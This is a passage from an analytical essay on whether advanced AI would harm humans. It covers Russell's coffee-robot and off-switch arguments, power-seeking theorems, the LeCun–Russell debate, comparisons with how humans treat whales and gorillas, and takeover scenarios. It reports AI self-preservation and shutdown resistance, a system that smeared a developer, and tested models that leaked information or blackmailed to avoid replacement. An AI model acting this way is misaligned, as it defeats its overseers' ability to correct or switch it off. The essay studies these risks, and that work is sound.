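Assuming, as in the table, that any retaliation ends the task before the first delivery, a robot with a thousand-day job would attack even with an 89 percent chance of being destroyed. If the job has no end date, the robot can expect to deliver no more than 99 cups if it leaves the person alone, but the number it could deliver after an attack has no limit, so only practically certain retaliation would deter it. Zador's objection is therefore strong for short tasks but weak for open-ended ones.

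The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty h from the objective when the robot injures someone. If nobody retaliates, the robot with one cup to deliver attacks only if h is less than 0.01, so a tiny penalty makes it safe. The robot with the thousand-day job needs a penalty of more than 901 cups, but a designer could easily set it to a million.

Deciding what the penalty should cover is harder. A robot that loses a million points for injuring someone will not touch the person, but it might lock the kitchen door so that the person can't reach the off switch. This plan hurts nobody, so no penalty applies, and it is worth 1 rather than 0.99. Zador himself wrote that an omnipotent robot would have countless alternatives to killing, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. Russell answered that he also wants to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

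A more capable robot would not obviously do less harm. One that moves faster gives the person less time to intervene. If this cuts the chance of being switched off from 0.01 to 0.001, the robot has a tenth as much to gain from an attack. But a robot that can hide what it has done, or act before anyone notices, also faces less retaliation. The claim that violence is wasteful depends on the drop in gain outweighing the drop in retaliation.

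### From one robot to most goals

Russell's robot is a simple case of a more general argument, which the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro set out in "The Basic AI Drives" (2008) using the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that unless its designers take special care, a robot whose only goal is to win at chess will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His argument assumes a system that behaves roughly like a rational economic agent with a stable measure of value, and he expected self-improving systems to become more like this over time.

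Bostrom's "The Superintelligent Will" (2012) named the instrumental convergence thesis and formulated it more carefully. He argued that an agent whose final goals extend into the future has a reason to preserve itself, because it can do more to achieve them if it still exists. This fits the coffee calculation, where the robot's reason to survive grew with the length of the job.

Neither of these papers contained a proof. In the Facebook thread, Zador guessed that killing all humans would be the best strategy in so few scenarios that they have "measure 0", the mathematical term for a negligible share. Checking a claim like that requires a way of counting goals. Alexander Turner and colleagues provided one in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" (2021), though they studied milder behavior than killing humans. They defined power roughly as an agent's average ability to achieve a wide variety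 of goals, and proved that in many environments most goals make it optimal to keep options open, which usually includes avoiding shutdown.

The proof relies on symmetry, as a small example shows. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leads to one final outcome, or stay on and choose among four others. Each possible goal gives the five outcomes random values, all drawn in the same way. Shutdown is best only when its outcome gets the highest value, which happens for one goal in five. If staying on gives access to 99 outcomes, it happens for one goal in a hundred. None of these goals includes survival, but staying on is best for most of them because it makes more outcomes available.

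The theorem applies only to an agent that sees the whole state of its environment and behaves optimally. Its claim about "most goals" is a count over possible goals, whereas designers choose goals deliberately. Turner and his colleagues did not claim to have proved that real superintelligent machines would seek power. In a 2022 paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli dropped the requirement of optimal behavior and showed that the tendency to seek power also appears in less rational decision-makers, as long as adjusting their settings can redirect them toward many different outcomes.

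Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar extended the result to trained agents in 2023. They assumed that an agent learns a goal consistent with its training rewards, and showed that such an agent would probably avoid shutdown in a new situation. That assumption is open to dispute, because training a system with a reward need not make it pursue that reward, as Turner himself argued in 2022.

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow used decision theory to examine the thesis in "Instrumental Divergence" (2024) and found less support for it. He concluded that rational agents, even with random desires, tend to favor choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires and keep more choices open later. He did not find a similar bias toward the other items on Bostrom's list, such as self-preservation and acquiring resources, and he thought the biases he did find only weakly support predictions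 of catastrophe.

Disabling a person is also a much more specific act than keeping options open, which an agent may do by charging its battery. The theorems make it plausible that a machine would value staying on for most randomly picked goals, but they don't show what it would do to stay on or whether people would pick such goals.

### LeCun's five replies

LeCun gave Russell five replies, and the main one was that people would choose better goals. Nobody in the thread directly answered the first, which was that the robot's incentive to preserve itself ends when the coffee arrives.

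His second reply was that one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguards. His third was that competent designers would also include a way to add new terms to the objective when something unforeseen went wrong. He compared this to how education and laws correct human behavior, and predicted that machines would be easier to correct because engineers can change their objectives directly. He likened worrying about machines without safeguards to worrying about cars without brakes. The computer scientist Francesca Rossi likewise asked why anyone would build a coffee machine that did not understand that coffee is not worth a human life. She acknowledged, though, that aligning machine values with human values was still a research challenge.

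Russell answered that people build machines with the wrong objective all the time. The standard method in AI assumes a fixed, known objective, and he gave the example of social media systems that select content to maximize clicks. LeCun replied that Facebook, where he worked, had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Each man thought this proved his point, Russell because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reaches billions of people, and LeCun because the company had noticed the side effects and changed the objective.

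The Facebook case supports both of them up to a point. Competent engineers gave a powerful system a bad objective, so LeCun can't assume that nobody would be that careless. But they also corrected the objective, and the system did nothing to stop them. The coffee robot would have a reason to prevent such a correction, because a new objective might mean less coffee. A mechanism for updating the objective therefore works only if the machine doesn't interfere with it.

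In *Tech Prophecy*, Pinker considers a machine that floods a town because its only goal is to maintain the water level behind a dam. He calls such scenarios self-refuting because they require designers clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough not to test it. The machine would also have to be brilliant and yet misunderstand a simple instruction. Pinker sees weighing conflicting goals and interpreting what a speaker intends as part of intelligence.

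Pinker's point about testing is reasonable, but his point about misunderstanding conflicts with his own distinction between intelligence and motivation. A machine could understand that its designers don't want the town flooded and still have no goal that gives this any weight. Pinker would need a further argument that engineers will reliably link a machine's understanding to its goals, which the definition of intelligence can't settle.

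LeCun's fourth and fifth replies concern whether people would win a conflict. He argued that even a superintelligent machine has physical needs and weaknesses that a less intelligent opponent could exploit, just as a virus with no intelligence can kill a person. Pinker similarly says that without human cooperation an AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat", unable to build its own processors or power supply. If they are right, retaliation is likely to succeed and r is high. The threat of retaliation could deter a machine that reasons well, but it does not remove the motive, and r will fall if people give machines control of factories and power stations.

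The fifth reply was that a machine designed only to neutralize a dangerous one would always win if the two had similar computing power, because specialized machines beat general ones. Russell called the proposed armed protector robots "frankly terrifying" and remarked that the National Rifle Association, the American gun lobby, would presumably approve. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of modern AI, took him to mean that the defenders would have weapons and might also have faulty goals. LeCun replied that the defenders would be more like police than an army, with authority only over other AI systems.

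Russell's proposal was to stop giving machines fixed objectives. He and three colleagues had worked out the idea in a 2016 paper, "The Off-Switch Game", in which a robot is unsure what the person wants. Suppose the robot estimates a 70 percent chance that the person wants coffee and a 30 percent chance that they don't. Fetching it is worth 1 if they want it and −1 if they don't, so going ahead has an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the robot instead lets the person switch it off whenever the coffee is unwelcome, that case is worth 0 instead of −1 and the expected value rises to 0.7, which gives the robot a reason to leave the switch alone. This works only while the robot remains uncertain and the person makes good decisions, but it shows that a goal-directed machine need not resist shutdown.

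### What divides the two sides

In Bengio's summary of the thread, LeCun and Zador thought it would be stupid to build machines without rules that protect people, while Russell doubted that anyone could write rules without gaps. A sufficiently powerful AI might exploit such gaps, much as powerful corporations can act legally but immorally. Bengio thought the central question was whether people can handle misaligned values. He suspected that a 99.9 percent probability of success would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell, though neither LeCun nor Zador endorsed that figure. With about eight billion people alive, a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to an expected loss of about eight million lives, so people can agree about the probability and still disagree about whether to worry.

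Bengio added a separate concern that even if careful engineers can build safe machines, a single greedy or foolish person might release a dangerous one.

LeCun located the disagreement in much the same place. He accepted that nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, and that objectives must therefore be changeable. But he doubted that people would accidentally create a machine with a bad objective that was both impossible to modify and powerful enough to threaten humanity. He wrote that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such. Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, which in the terms used here is mostly side-effect harm. Nobody designed corporations to endanger humanity, but fossil fuel companies pursued profit and, in his view, outwitted everyone else for decades.

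LeCun also objected that the debate was premature because no AI system in 2019 was autonomous. He argued that systems learned from an objective during training and then carried out their task without referring to it. Companies now run agents that plan and act over many steps, so the claim about autonomy is out of date. The claim about objectives still has some force, because a language model in use does not necessarily calculate the value of every plan as the coffee robot does. But this also makes LeCun's remedy harder to apply, since there may be no explicit objective inside the model for engineers to edit.

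### Their positions in 2025 and 2026

LeCun has become more specific about the drives he wants machines to have. In 2025, Crest Africa reported his view that AI systems need built-in objectives such as "submission to humans" and "empathy", and simpler rules like not running people over. He described these as the AI equivalent of animal instincts. Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, a summary of one of his talks, adds that he expects such guardrails to make AI safe by construction and that he compares the task to making aircraft safe.

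LeCun wants engineers to install good drives in machines, so his case does not rest on machines having none. The details of the design therefore matter. *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* examines his proposed design and argues that several of its built-in motivations work directly against human control. LeCun himself says such machines would also have something like emotions, arising from their built-in costs and their expectations about outcomes.

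Russell disagrees with the comparison to aircraft. In *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), an interview with the German business newspaper Handelsblatt, he says that AI companies should have to prove their systems safe before building human-level AI, but that "safe" is much harder to define for an AI than for a plane. In February 2026 he told an interviewer at a summit in New Delhi that AI systems might take control, with human civilization as "collateral damage" (The Jakarta Post, 2026), but he still doesn't think the machines would need to hate anyone.

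Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who puts the risk of human extinction from AI at 20 percent or more, challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* and stood by his view that most doom scenarios are preposterous, including one in which an AI turns human bodies into paperclips. *哈佛大学心理学家* ("Harvard psychologist", 2026), a Chinese news summary from IT之家, reports that he thinks these scenarios confuse intelligence with the desire to dominate. It adds that he admits underestimating how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents seriously, and recommends careful safety engineering with independent oversight.

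The paperclip machine is a poor example of that confusion, because its only goal is to make paperclips, not to dominate. The same is true of the AI in a scenario that Pinker (2026) quotes at the start of his longer reply in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*. In the scenario, taken from "AI 2027", a 2025 forecast that Alexander co-wrote, an AI covers the land with factories and solar panels, then kills the remaining humans because they are "too much of an impediment". This may be far-fetched for many reasons, but the AI has the same motive as the coffee robot. A critic has to explain why an attack would not serve the AI's goal, or why nobody would build a machine with such a goal, and pointing out that machines lack male ambition doesn't explain either.

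In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander disputes a different part of Pinker's case, the claim that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep increasing. He notes that newer language models are better than older ones at almost everything, and cites research in which a single factor explains about 80 percent of the variation in their test scores. This matters for the coffee robot because the chance of successful retaliation depends on how capable the machine is. If Pinker were right that AI will remain a collection of narrow skills, people would have many ways to stop it. Recent evidence supports Alexander's view, although better scores do not show what goals a model will have.

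In 2025, Bengio told the Wall Street Journal that machines that are much smarter than people and have their own preservation goals would be like a competitor to humanity, as Fortune recounts. By January 2026, his new research had improved his outlook "by a big margin", according to Goldman (2026).

### Drives learned from human text

Zador and LeCun wrote their article before chatbots based on large language models came into wide use. These models did not evolve, but companies train them on huge amounts of text written by people, who did. To predict what a frightened, proud or vengeful person would write next, a model has to learn a lot about how such people behave. Finviz's *Stuart Russell Says AI Could Turn Humans 'Into Less Than A Human'* quotes Russell calling current systems "human imitators". If he is right, a model could acquire something like a survival drive by imitating people,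 without evolving one or working out that survival helps it complete a task.

Some evidence supports this, but it is hard to interpret. Fortune (2026) describes University of California research in which AI models acted to preserve other models. The researchers suggest that the models may have been reproducing a pattern in human data, since people protect relatives and sometimes strangers. They also mention a general reluctance to harm other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity", so they have not settled on a cause.

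Russell has also described an AI system that wrote a public post smearing a software developer who had rejected its code. Kerala Kaumudi's *Artificial Intelligence is taking revenge, published "hit piece" against developer* (2026) calls this revenge. The post does look like the product of wounded pride, which is behind much human aggression, but the system may have been copying how aggrieved programmers write online, or trying to pressure the developer into accepting the code. Fiction is another possible influence. In *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Mounk mentions but does not pursue the idea that models might learn from science fiction how an AI is supposed to take over the world.

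The coffee robot has a reason to stay on only while doing so helps it deliver coffee, so it should accept shutdown once it has finished or if another robot can take over. A model that had picked up self-preservation from human writing might resist even then, and might resist more when its situation resembled a story about a threatened machine. LeCun's first reply would not apply to such a model, because its drive to keep running would not end with the task. Tests that vary whether a model still has a goal to protect can help distinguish the two drives.

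The premise that AI has no inherited drives reasonably described the coffee robot and most systems in 2019, but it fits language models badly because they learn from human writing. Learning from the words of the most violent people does not make a model as dangerous as they are, because human writing also contains affection, guilt and a strong reluctance to kill. A model that can pick up human fear from it can presumably pick these up too.

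## How humans treat weaker species

Nobody has observed a mind far more intelligent than a human one, but there is a long record of how humans treat less intelligent animals. That record is a fairly direct test of the claim that hostility requires fear or inferiority, because most of these animals pose no threat to people and give them no reason to feel inferior. Both sides of the debate about AI cite it, usually with ants or gorillas as the example.

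### Ants and gorillas

The Future of Life Institute reproduces an answer in which Hawking contrasted malice with competence and asked the reader to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. The reader is "probably not an evil ant-hater", but the flood would still drown the ants.

Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, uses ants to answer Michael Shermer, the founder of Skeptic magazine, who had argued that a computer would need emotions to be dangerous. Torres replies that a bulldozer with its throttle wedged open can wreck a city without feeling anything.

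Builders who destroy an anthill kill the ants as a side effect of construction. Torres concludes from this example that even a slightly misaligned superintelligence could cause human extinction in the same way. The example doesn't support that conclusion, because the builders give the ants' lives no weight at all, while a slightly misaligned machine might give human lives some.

Ants as a group are also doing well. In 2022, Patrick Schultheiss and colleagues estimated that there are about 20 quadrillion ants and that they outweigh all wild birds and mammals combined. Indifferent builders destroy the colonies in their way, but they would wipe out ants only if they wanted nearly all the ground.

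In a 2016 essay for Scientific American, Stuart Russell remarked that if gorillas had accidentally created humans, they would probably be wishing they hadn't. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he raises what he calls the gorilla problem, which is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy in a world with much more intelligent machines. In the passage, which Emmons quotes, Russell notes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally produced the human line about ten million years ago, and he asks how gorillas feel about it now.

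The gorilla problem exists even when people mean gorillas no harm. A gorilla in a well-guarded reserve still depends on people's decisions for its survival, and they could stop guarding it. NDTV's *Can AI Destroy Humanity?* reports Russell asking how people could keep power forever over entities more powerful than they are. NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy* reports him saying that chimpanzees can't understand how humans could make them extinct, because they have no conception of nuclear weapons. If he is right, people's inability to think of a way a machine could defeat them is weak evidence that it couldn't.

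### What humans have done

Ecologists often compare groups of animals by biomass, the total weight of all their living members. Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world’s mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025) gives these shares for mammals:

| Group | Share of mammal biomass |
| --- | --- |
| Humans | 36% |
| Livestock and pets | 59% |
| Wild mammals | 5% |

Cattle account for 38 percent of the total weight of the world's mammals. Wild land mammals make up only 2 percent, according to Our World in Data's *Just ten species make up almost half the weight* (2025).

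The figure for wild mammals is the least certain. Researchers have total counts for only about 6 percent of land species and estimate the rest with a statistical model, although the counted species make up most of the weight. Santini and colleagues instead extrapolated from local population densities and got 55 million tonnes for just 158 species. Greenspoon, Rosenberg and colleagues object in *Reply to Santini et al* (2024) that about 85 percent of that weight comes from ten species and that the method gives implausibly large populations. But even 55 million tonnes is only a twentieth of the roughly 1.1 billion tonnes that all mammals weigh.

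The imbalance is fairly recent. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025), by Lior Greenspoon and colleagues, estimates that wild mammals weighed about 200 million tonnes in the 1850s, roughly as much as humans and their domesticated mammals combined. The Weizmann Institute of Science, where Greenspoon works, puts the weight of wild mammals today at about 60 million tonnes. It says the total weight of humans has grown by about 700 percent since 1850, and that of domesticated mammals by about 400 percent.

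Marine mammals fell from about 130 million tonnes to 40 million, which accounts for 90 of the 140 million tonnes lost. Nature Asia attributes the marine decline mainly to the large whales, but warns that estimates for the 19th century are uncertain. Whalers killed whales deliberately, to get oil and meat. By weight, therefore, instrumental harm probably accounts for more of the decline than the side-effect harm in the anthill example.

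*Humpback whale genomes reflect the increased efficiency of commercial whaling* estimates that about 66,900 humpbacks lived in the Southern Ocean around 1600. It puts the number at only about 1,400 in 1930, after industrial whalers had moved there from the north, though these whalers had more to fear from the weather than from the whales.

Technology gave people an alternative to whale oil but also made whaling more profitable, and for several decades the second effect was stronger. Kerosene began to replace whale oil in lamps in the 1860s, which is in a sense what a defender of the efficiency claim would expect from a more capable society. But whalers killed nearly three million whales in the 20th century, far more than ever before. Faster ships and explosive harpoons had made whaling cheaper, and manufacturers had found new uses for the oil in margarine and soap.

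The decline of the great apes has more varied causes. Andrew Plumptre and colleagues estimated in 2016 that the number of Grauer's gorillas, which live in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, had fallen from about 17,000 to 3,800 in two decades. Miners and armed groups had hunted them for meat. Maria Voigt and colleagues estimated in 2018 that Borneo had lost more than 100,000 orangutans in 16 years. Loggers and plantation companies cleared much of their habitat, but many also disappeared from areas that were still forested, which suggests that people were killing them. Disease also kills apes, and one outbreak of Ebola killed about 5,000 gorillas in the early 2000s.

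Sorting examples by what people wanted separates the kinds of harm.

| What people did | What they wanted | Kind of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whalers harpooned whales | Oil and meat | Instrumental |
| Miners shot gorillas | Food | Instrumental |
| Farmers shot orangutans that raided their crops | A safe harvest | Instrumental |
| Farmers bred and slaughtered cattle | Meat, milk and leather | Instrumental |
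| Hunters caught gorillas in snares meant for antelope | Antelope | Side effect |
| Companies cleared forest where orangutans lived | Land for oil palms | Side effect |
| Londoners of Shakespeare's day watched dogs attack a chained bear | Entertainment | Close to malice |

Only the farmers with orangutans in their crops were responding to a threat from the animals. The whalers and miners were neither threatened by their victims nor inferior to them, but they did serious harm on purpose, so they are counterexamples to the claim that hostility requires fear or inferiority. Cruelty for entertainment accounts for very little of the decline in wild mammals.

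### Humans also protect other species

Humans are the only animals that set up nature reserves. In the Virunga mountains of central Africa, where rangers and vets look after the mountain gorillas, the population rose from about 250 in 1981 to 604 in 2016. North America's white-tailed deer have also recovered thanks to conservation, but such gains are small compared with the losses among larger animals (Daily Maverick, 2025). In 1850, African elephants alone weighed about as much as all wild land mammals do now.

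Commercial whaling largely ended with an international moratorium, which Nautilus' *Humans Have Upended the World's Balance of Mammals* (2025) dates to 1986. Marine mammal biomass has grown since but is still about 70 percent below its 1850s level. About 22,000 humpbacks now winter mainly in the eastern South Pacific, a third of the estimated number in the Southern Ocean before industrial whaling.

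*Discovering the world's most endangered great whale species*, a study of news coverage, explains that countries began to monitor and manage whale stocks to keep the whaling industry viable. People in Western countries became kinder to whales only later, as industrial whaling was collapsing and protecting whales cost less. The lower cost doesn't make their concern insincere, but it does make it hard to tell how much that concern helped whales.

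The people who saved the whales knew more about whales than those who had hunted them, had other sources of oil, and had come to value whales differently, but they were not more intelligent in any sense relevant to AI research. In the same decades, their societies raised and slaughtered more livestock than ever. Human concern for animals is real but selective, and it is often weaker than the desire for cheap products.

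### Would a more intelligent mind care more?

Rafizadeh hopes that the human record reflects too little intelligence. He writes that the most intelligent people he meets tend to be among the kindest and most peaceful. But he says he isn't using "intelligence" in its usual sense. If kindness is part of what he means by the word, his observation is true by definition, and we can't infer anything from it about a machine that is merely very good at mathematics and planning.

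His column also cites the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who proposes building "maternal instincts" into AI so that it values people as a mother values her child. This is hard to reconcile with the hope that intelligence brings kindness, since engineers would not have to add such instincts if they came with intelligence.

The British philosopher David Pearce argues that a mind can't fully understand agony without knowing what it feels like, and that anyone who knows this has a reason to stop it. He points to people with mirror-touch synesthesia, who feel a touch on their own body when they see someone else touched, and so would find it hard to be indifferent to someone else's burn. A "full-spectrum" superintelligence, as Pearce calls it, would represent every sentient creature's experience this accurately. Giving its own pain more weight than anyone else's would then be a kind of ignorance,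 like believing that distant objects are small because they look small.

The argument is appealing because much human cruelty depends on not knowing, or not thinking about, what the victim feels. Many people who eat pork would rather not watch a pig die. But a torturer can be good at judging what hurts. Pearce can answer that the torturer only predicts the pain without sharing it, and so lacks full understanding. This answer saves the argument but makes it less relevant to AI, because a machine could run a factory or defeat an army using only predictions. Pearce also doubts that digital computers can have unified conscious experience. If he is right, the machines people are building would lack the understanding that he expects to produce compassion.

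Even an AI that felt human pain would not necessarily be safe. If it found suffering unbearable, it could end that suffering by curing people or by killing them painlessly, and it would need some further value to prefer the cure.

In "Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?" (2024), the philosopher Leonard Dung examines two other arguments that intelligence leads to good goals. The first is that intelligence and moral reasoning depend on each other, so a superintelligence would have to be good at moral reasoning. Dung replies that this argument rests on a misunderstanding of the orthogonality thesis, which allows an agent to reason well about ethics without wanting to be ethical.

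The second route combines moral realism, the view that there are moral facts, with internalism, the view that anyone who judges an act wrong is thereby motivated to avoid it. On this argument, a superintelligence would discover the moral facts and so be motivated to act on them. Dung thinks this misreads internalism, which connects motivation to an agent's own moral judgments. A machine might predict people's moral judgments perfectly without making any itself, and even if it did make them, the resulting motive could be too weak to outweigh its other goals.

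Dung adds that current AI research gives reasons to think a superintelligence could have bad goals. His paper replies to the claim that a superintelligence must be moral. It leaves open whether the machines people build are likely to be moral.

### Cooperation, avoidance or neglect

Another argument for optimism is based on how humans treat species in general, not just large mammals. Humans have never tried to exterminate most species, and their relations with them usually follow one of three patterns. In the first, both sides benefit, as with people and honeybees. In the second, each side finds it easier to avoid the other, as people and jellyfish mostly do. In the third, the stronger side ignores the weaker one, as people do with plankton. If a misaligned AI treated people similarly, it would be more likely to cooperate with them, avoid them or ignore them than to destroy them.

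Cooperation can develop even between predator and prey. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves walk among their young, though the wolves could easily take them. Zoologists think the wolves leave the young alone because they catch more rodents near the herd. The monkeys may get some protection from other predators.

A defender of this view can also argue that greater capability need not make an attack more likely, because better technology makes avoidance and cooperation easier as well as killing. A diver who could instantly kill any jellyfish that came near would have little reason to exterminate jellyfish everywhere. People might even hire ants to inspect narrow pipes if they could communicate with them, and a superintelligence could certainly communicate with people.

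The main difficulty is deciding which species to count. Plankton vastly outnumber whales, so counting how humans treat every living thing will make them look mostly harmless. But people are large, use a lot of land and energy, and would compete with a machine that needed either. Orangutans, whose forest stands on land that companies want, are arguably a closer comparison for people than plankton are. Proponents of the optimistic argument concede that indifference has already destroyed many rainforest species, and that how a machine treated people would depend on its goals.

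Usefulness also gives limited protection. The number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and trucks had taken over their work. Cattle are still useful and more numerous than ever, but few people would want to be treated like them. Some who make the argument accept that a machine might in effect domesticate humans, but think this need not be a catastrophe. Even if they are right, domesticated humans would have lost control of their future, which is what Russell means by the gorilla problem.

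Greater capability makes every option easier, but the balance between them can still change. In whaling, it shifted toward killing for decades and then away from it. The best guess about how a machine would act depends on its goals and how hard each option is for it, which we can't learn by counting species.

### A little sunlight

In a 2024 essay, "The Sun Is Big, But Superintelligences Will Not Spare Earth a Little Sunlight", Yudkowsky argues that a machine that wanted all the energy it could get would take Earth's sunlight too. He was answering people who argue that it would leave Earth alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere. Earth receives only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output. Yudkowsky compares the machine to Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury company LVMH, whose fortune he puts at 170 billion dollars. The same share of that fortune is about 77 dollars,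 which Arnault would hardly notice losing but still won't send to a stranger who asks.

The comparison supports the limited point that an agent with no concern for people will not spare them just because doing so would use few of its resources.

Yudkowsky also rejects the argument that an AI would spare humans in order to trade with them. The economist David Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage is that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. But the stronger party may still gain more by taking the weaker party's land than by trading. Suppose a farmer uses a field to produce goods worth 1 to a machine, while solar panels on the same field would be worth 100. The machine would do better to seize the field, unless doing so caused losses that outweighed the gain.

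In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, consider other reasons a superintelligence might keep people. They argue that it would not need human workers for long and would probably not want people as companions or pets, because something else would suit its preferences better. They add that it would have a reason not to leave people alone, since people who had built one superintelligence might build a rival.

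The strongest reply does not depend on people being useful. It is that a machine with even a very slight concern for them would spare them, because doing so would cost so little. Let w be the weight the machine gives to human survival, as a share of everything it values, and c the share of its resources that sparing people would use up. If the value it gets from its other goals is proportional to the resources it spends on them, it spares people whenever

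w > c.

With w at one in a million and c at 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰, the benefit is about 2,200 times the cost, so people would still live even if the machine were almost entirely selfish.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment research at OpenAI, has defended this kind of reply in exchanges with Soares. He notes that many humans would give up a little to spare a weaker species, and thinks an AI might end up with a similar preference. In 2023, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 percent and the chance of a takeover that kills most humans at 11 percent. He therefore expected most people to survive in about half of the cases where AI takes over, though he would still regard those cases as disasters.

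One weakness of this reply is that the share of resources a machine would give up to spare humans depends on timing. A machine that already collects most of the Sun's energy would lose very little by leaving Earth its sunlight. A machine that still has only Earth to work with would have to give up a much larger share of what it could use. It would also have to consider the risk that people might switch it off or build a competitor. If it gave human survival only a millionth of the weight it gave its other goals, that concern would not outweigh a one percent risk of losing everything.

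The machine might also care about something similar to people without wanting actual people to live as they choose. Humans liked wolves enough to breed dogs from them, and Our World in Data estimates that the world's dogs now weigh as much as all its wild land mammals combined. Someone who liked dogs and didn't think about wolves would be satisfied with this outcome. A machine with a slight preference for human-like things might similarly prefer a more convenient version of people, or think that a detailed record of humanity was enough.

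Many people care about gorillas, and gorilla habitat covers a tiny part of the Earth's surface, yet most gorilla populations have declined. This suggests that slight concern often fails to protect a species. But the people who would pay to save gorillas mostly live far away from those who hunt them or want their land, and neither group controls the other. A single machine in control of everything would not have this problem. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore strong if the machine gives no weight to people, but he needs a separate argument that it would give them none or would give weight to the wrong thing.

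### A virtuous machine could also be dangerous

All these arguments assume that the danger comes from too little concern for people. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested whether a machine trained to have a good character could be dangerous for another reason. An Aristotelian account of virtue includes honesty and justice, but also self-respect, excellence and the freedom to pursue one's own projects. A person with these qualities resists arbitrary interference, and a machine with them might do the same.

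The researchers used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model criticizes and rewrites answers to fit a list of principles, and a model then trains on the rewritten answers. They wrote three lists, describing a virtuous agent, a generic "helpful and harmless" assistant, and a subordinate agent that accepts human authority over its goals. The third list drew on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave". The main experiments used Mistral-7B, a small language model, and the researchers repeated the central results with two larger models.

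Del Pinal and colleagues first asked each model whether it would say, for example, that gaining all the power and influence it could was the best route to its goals. The 779 items covered subjects including power, wealth, self-improvement and independence from oversight. At every level of training, the virtuous models gave the most answers that the researchers classed as risky, and the subordinate models gave the fewest. An already safe generic model gave a larger share of risky answers after training on virtuous examples and a smaller share after training on subordinate ones.

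In 50 scenarios testing behavior, another AI played someone with plausible authority who pressed the model to give up something, such as computing power or the right to act without approval. In another 240 scenarios, the model read office emails about a planned change, such as its own replacement. The virtuous models resisted more than the subordinate ones in both tests.

The ranking reversed for ordinary misuse. The virtuous models were about as good as the generic ones at refusing to help with weapons, crime or harassment. The subordinate models were the worst, since a model trained to obey people is also more likely to obey people with bad intentions.

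The "risk" in these results includes both mild and serious behavior. In the email test, a model scored as resisting if it asked for a decision to be reconsidered, leaked information or blackmailed someone. A thoughtful employee might ask for reconsideration but would never leak information or blackmail anyone. The result is also less surprising than the paper's title suggests, because the virtuous constitution recommends autonomy and self-worth, and a model trained on it should be expected to defend them. A constitution that made humility or deference to legitimate authority central to virtue might give different results. Del Pinal and colleagues answer that a model without a strong sense of self and a right to demand reasons would resemble their subordinate agent, but they agree that other ideas of flourishing deserve study.

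The tests do not show that a virtuous superintelligence would harm anyone. Del Pinal and colleagues say they measured dispositions that would increase an AI's autonomy and power, not what it would ultimately do with that autonomy and power. They suggest it might let people flourish, perhaps only in areas "suitable" for human abilities. People would then be in the position of the gorillas in the well-guarded reserve. Training a machine to care about people could remove the danger of indifference without giving them a say in what the machine does for them.

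### Where the comparison breaks down

AI developers can choose which systems to keep, test them for kindness and correct them when they behave badly. Gorillas could do none of this with early humans because they did not design them. The Taipei Times (2024) contrasts the accident that produced humans with the deliberate development of AI. This difference gives people an advantage that no weaker species has had. They can use it mostly before AI becomes more powerful than they are, and it helps little if they can't tell whether the training has worked.

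The other difference between humans and AI is that humans evolved. According to *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on natural selection and AI, optimists respond to comparisons with evolved creatures by saying that AI is not an evolved creature. If they are right, the way humans treat other animals is a poor guide to what an AI will do.

This reply also removes some of the evidence for optimism, because the sympathy that leads people to rescue whales probably has evolutionary roots in caring for children and living among companions who needed one another. A machine without an evolutionary past can't be assumed to have either the greed of a whaler or the tenderness of someone who pushes a stranded dolphin back into the sea.

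Language models may still have human motives, because they learn from human writing. In Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell extends this point from survival to other human aims, such as wealth and power. If he is right, how humans have treated other species, including their efforts to protect them, is more relevant to language models than the argument from evolution suggests.

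The comparison with weaker species is least useful while people and machines are closer to equal. People may be able to switch off an AI or build a better one to counter it, whereas whales had no comparable power over whaling ships. This gives the AI a reason for caution and possibly a reason to strike first.

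## War between rational parties: is violence inefficient?

The claim that violence is wasteful is most plausible while people and machines can still do each other serious damage, because attacking someone who can hit back leads to heavy losses. Even a machine that hated people would suffer such losses in a war.

### The case that violence is wasteful

Mo Gawdat gives the most optimistic version. In a summary of an interview with him, the Lifeboat Foundation calls his reasoning the "minimum energy principle", which says that AI will bring order to chaos and solve problems with as little waste as possible. In an interview transcribed in The Singju Post's *The Next 15 Years Will Be Hell Before We Get To Heaven!* (2025), he predicts 12 to 15 years of dystopia, which he blames on humans using AI, and then "salvation" once people hand over control completely. He thinks the real problem is human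 stupidity and gives war as one of his main examples. He says the world spent $2.71 trillion on war in 2024 and could end extreme poverty for 10 to 12 percent of that.

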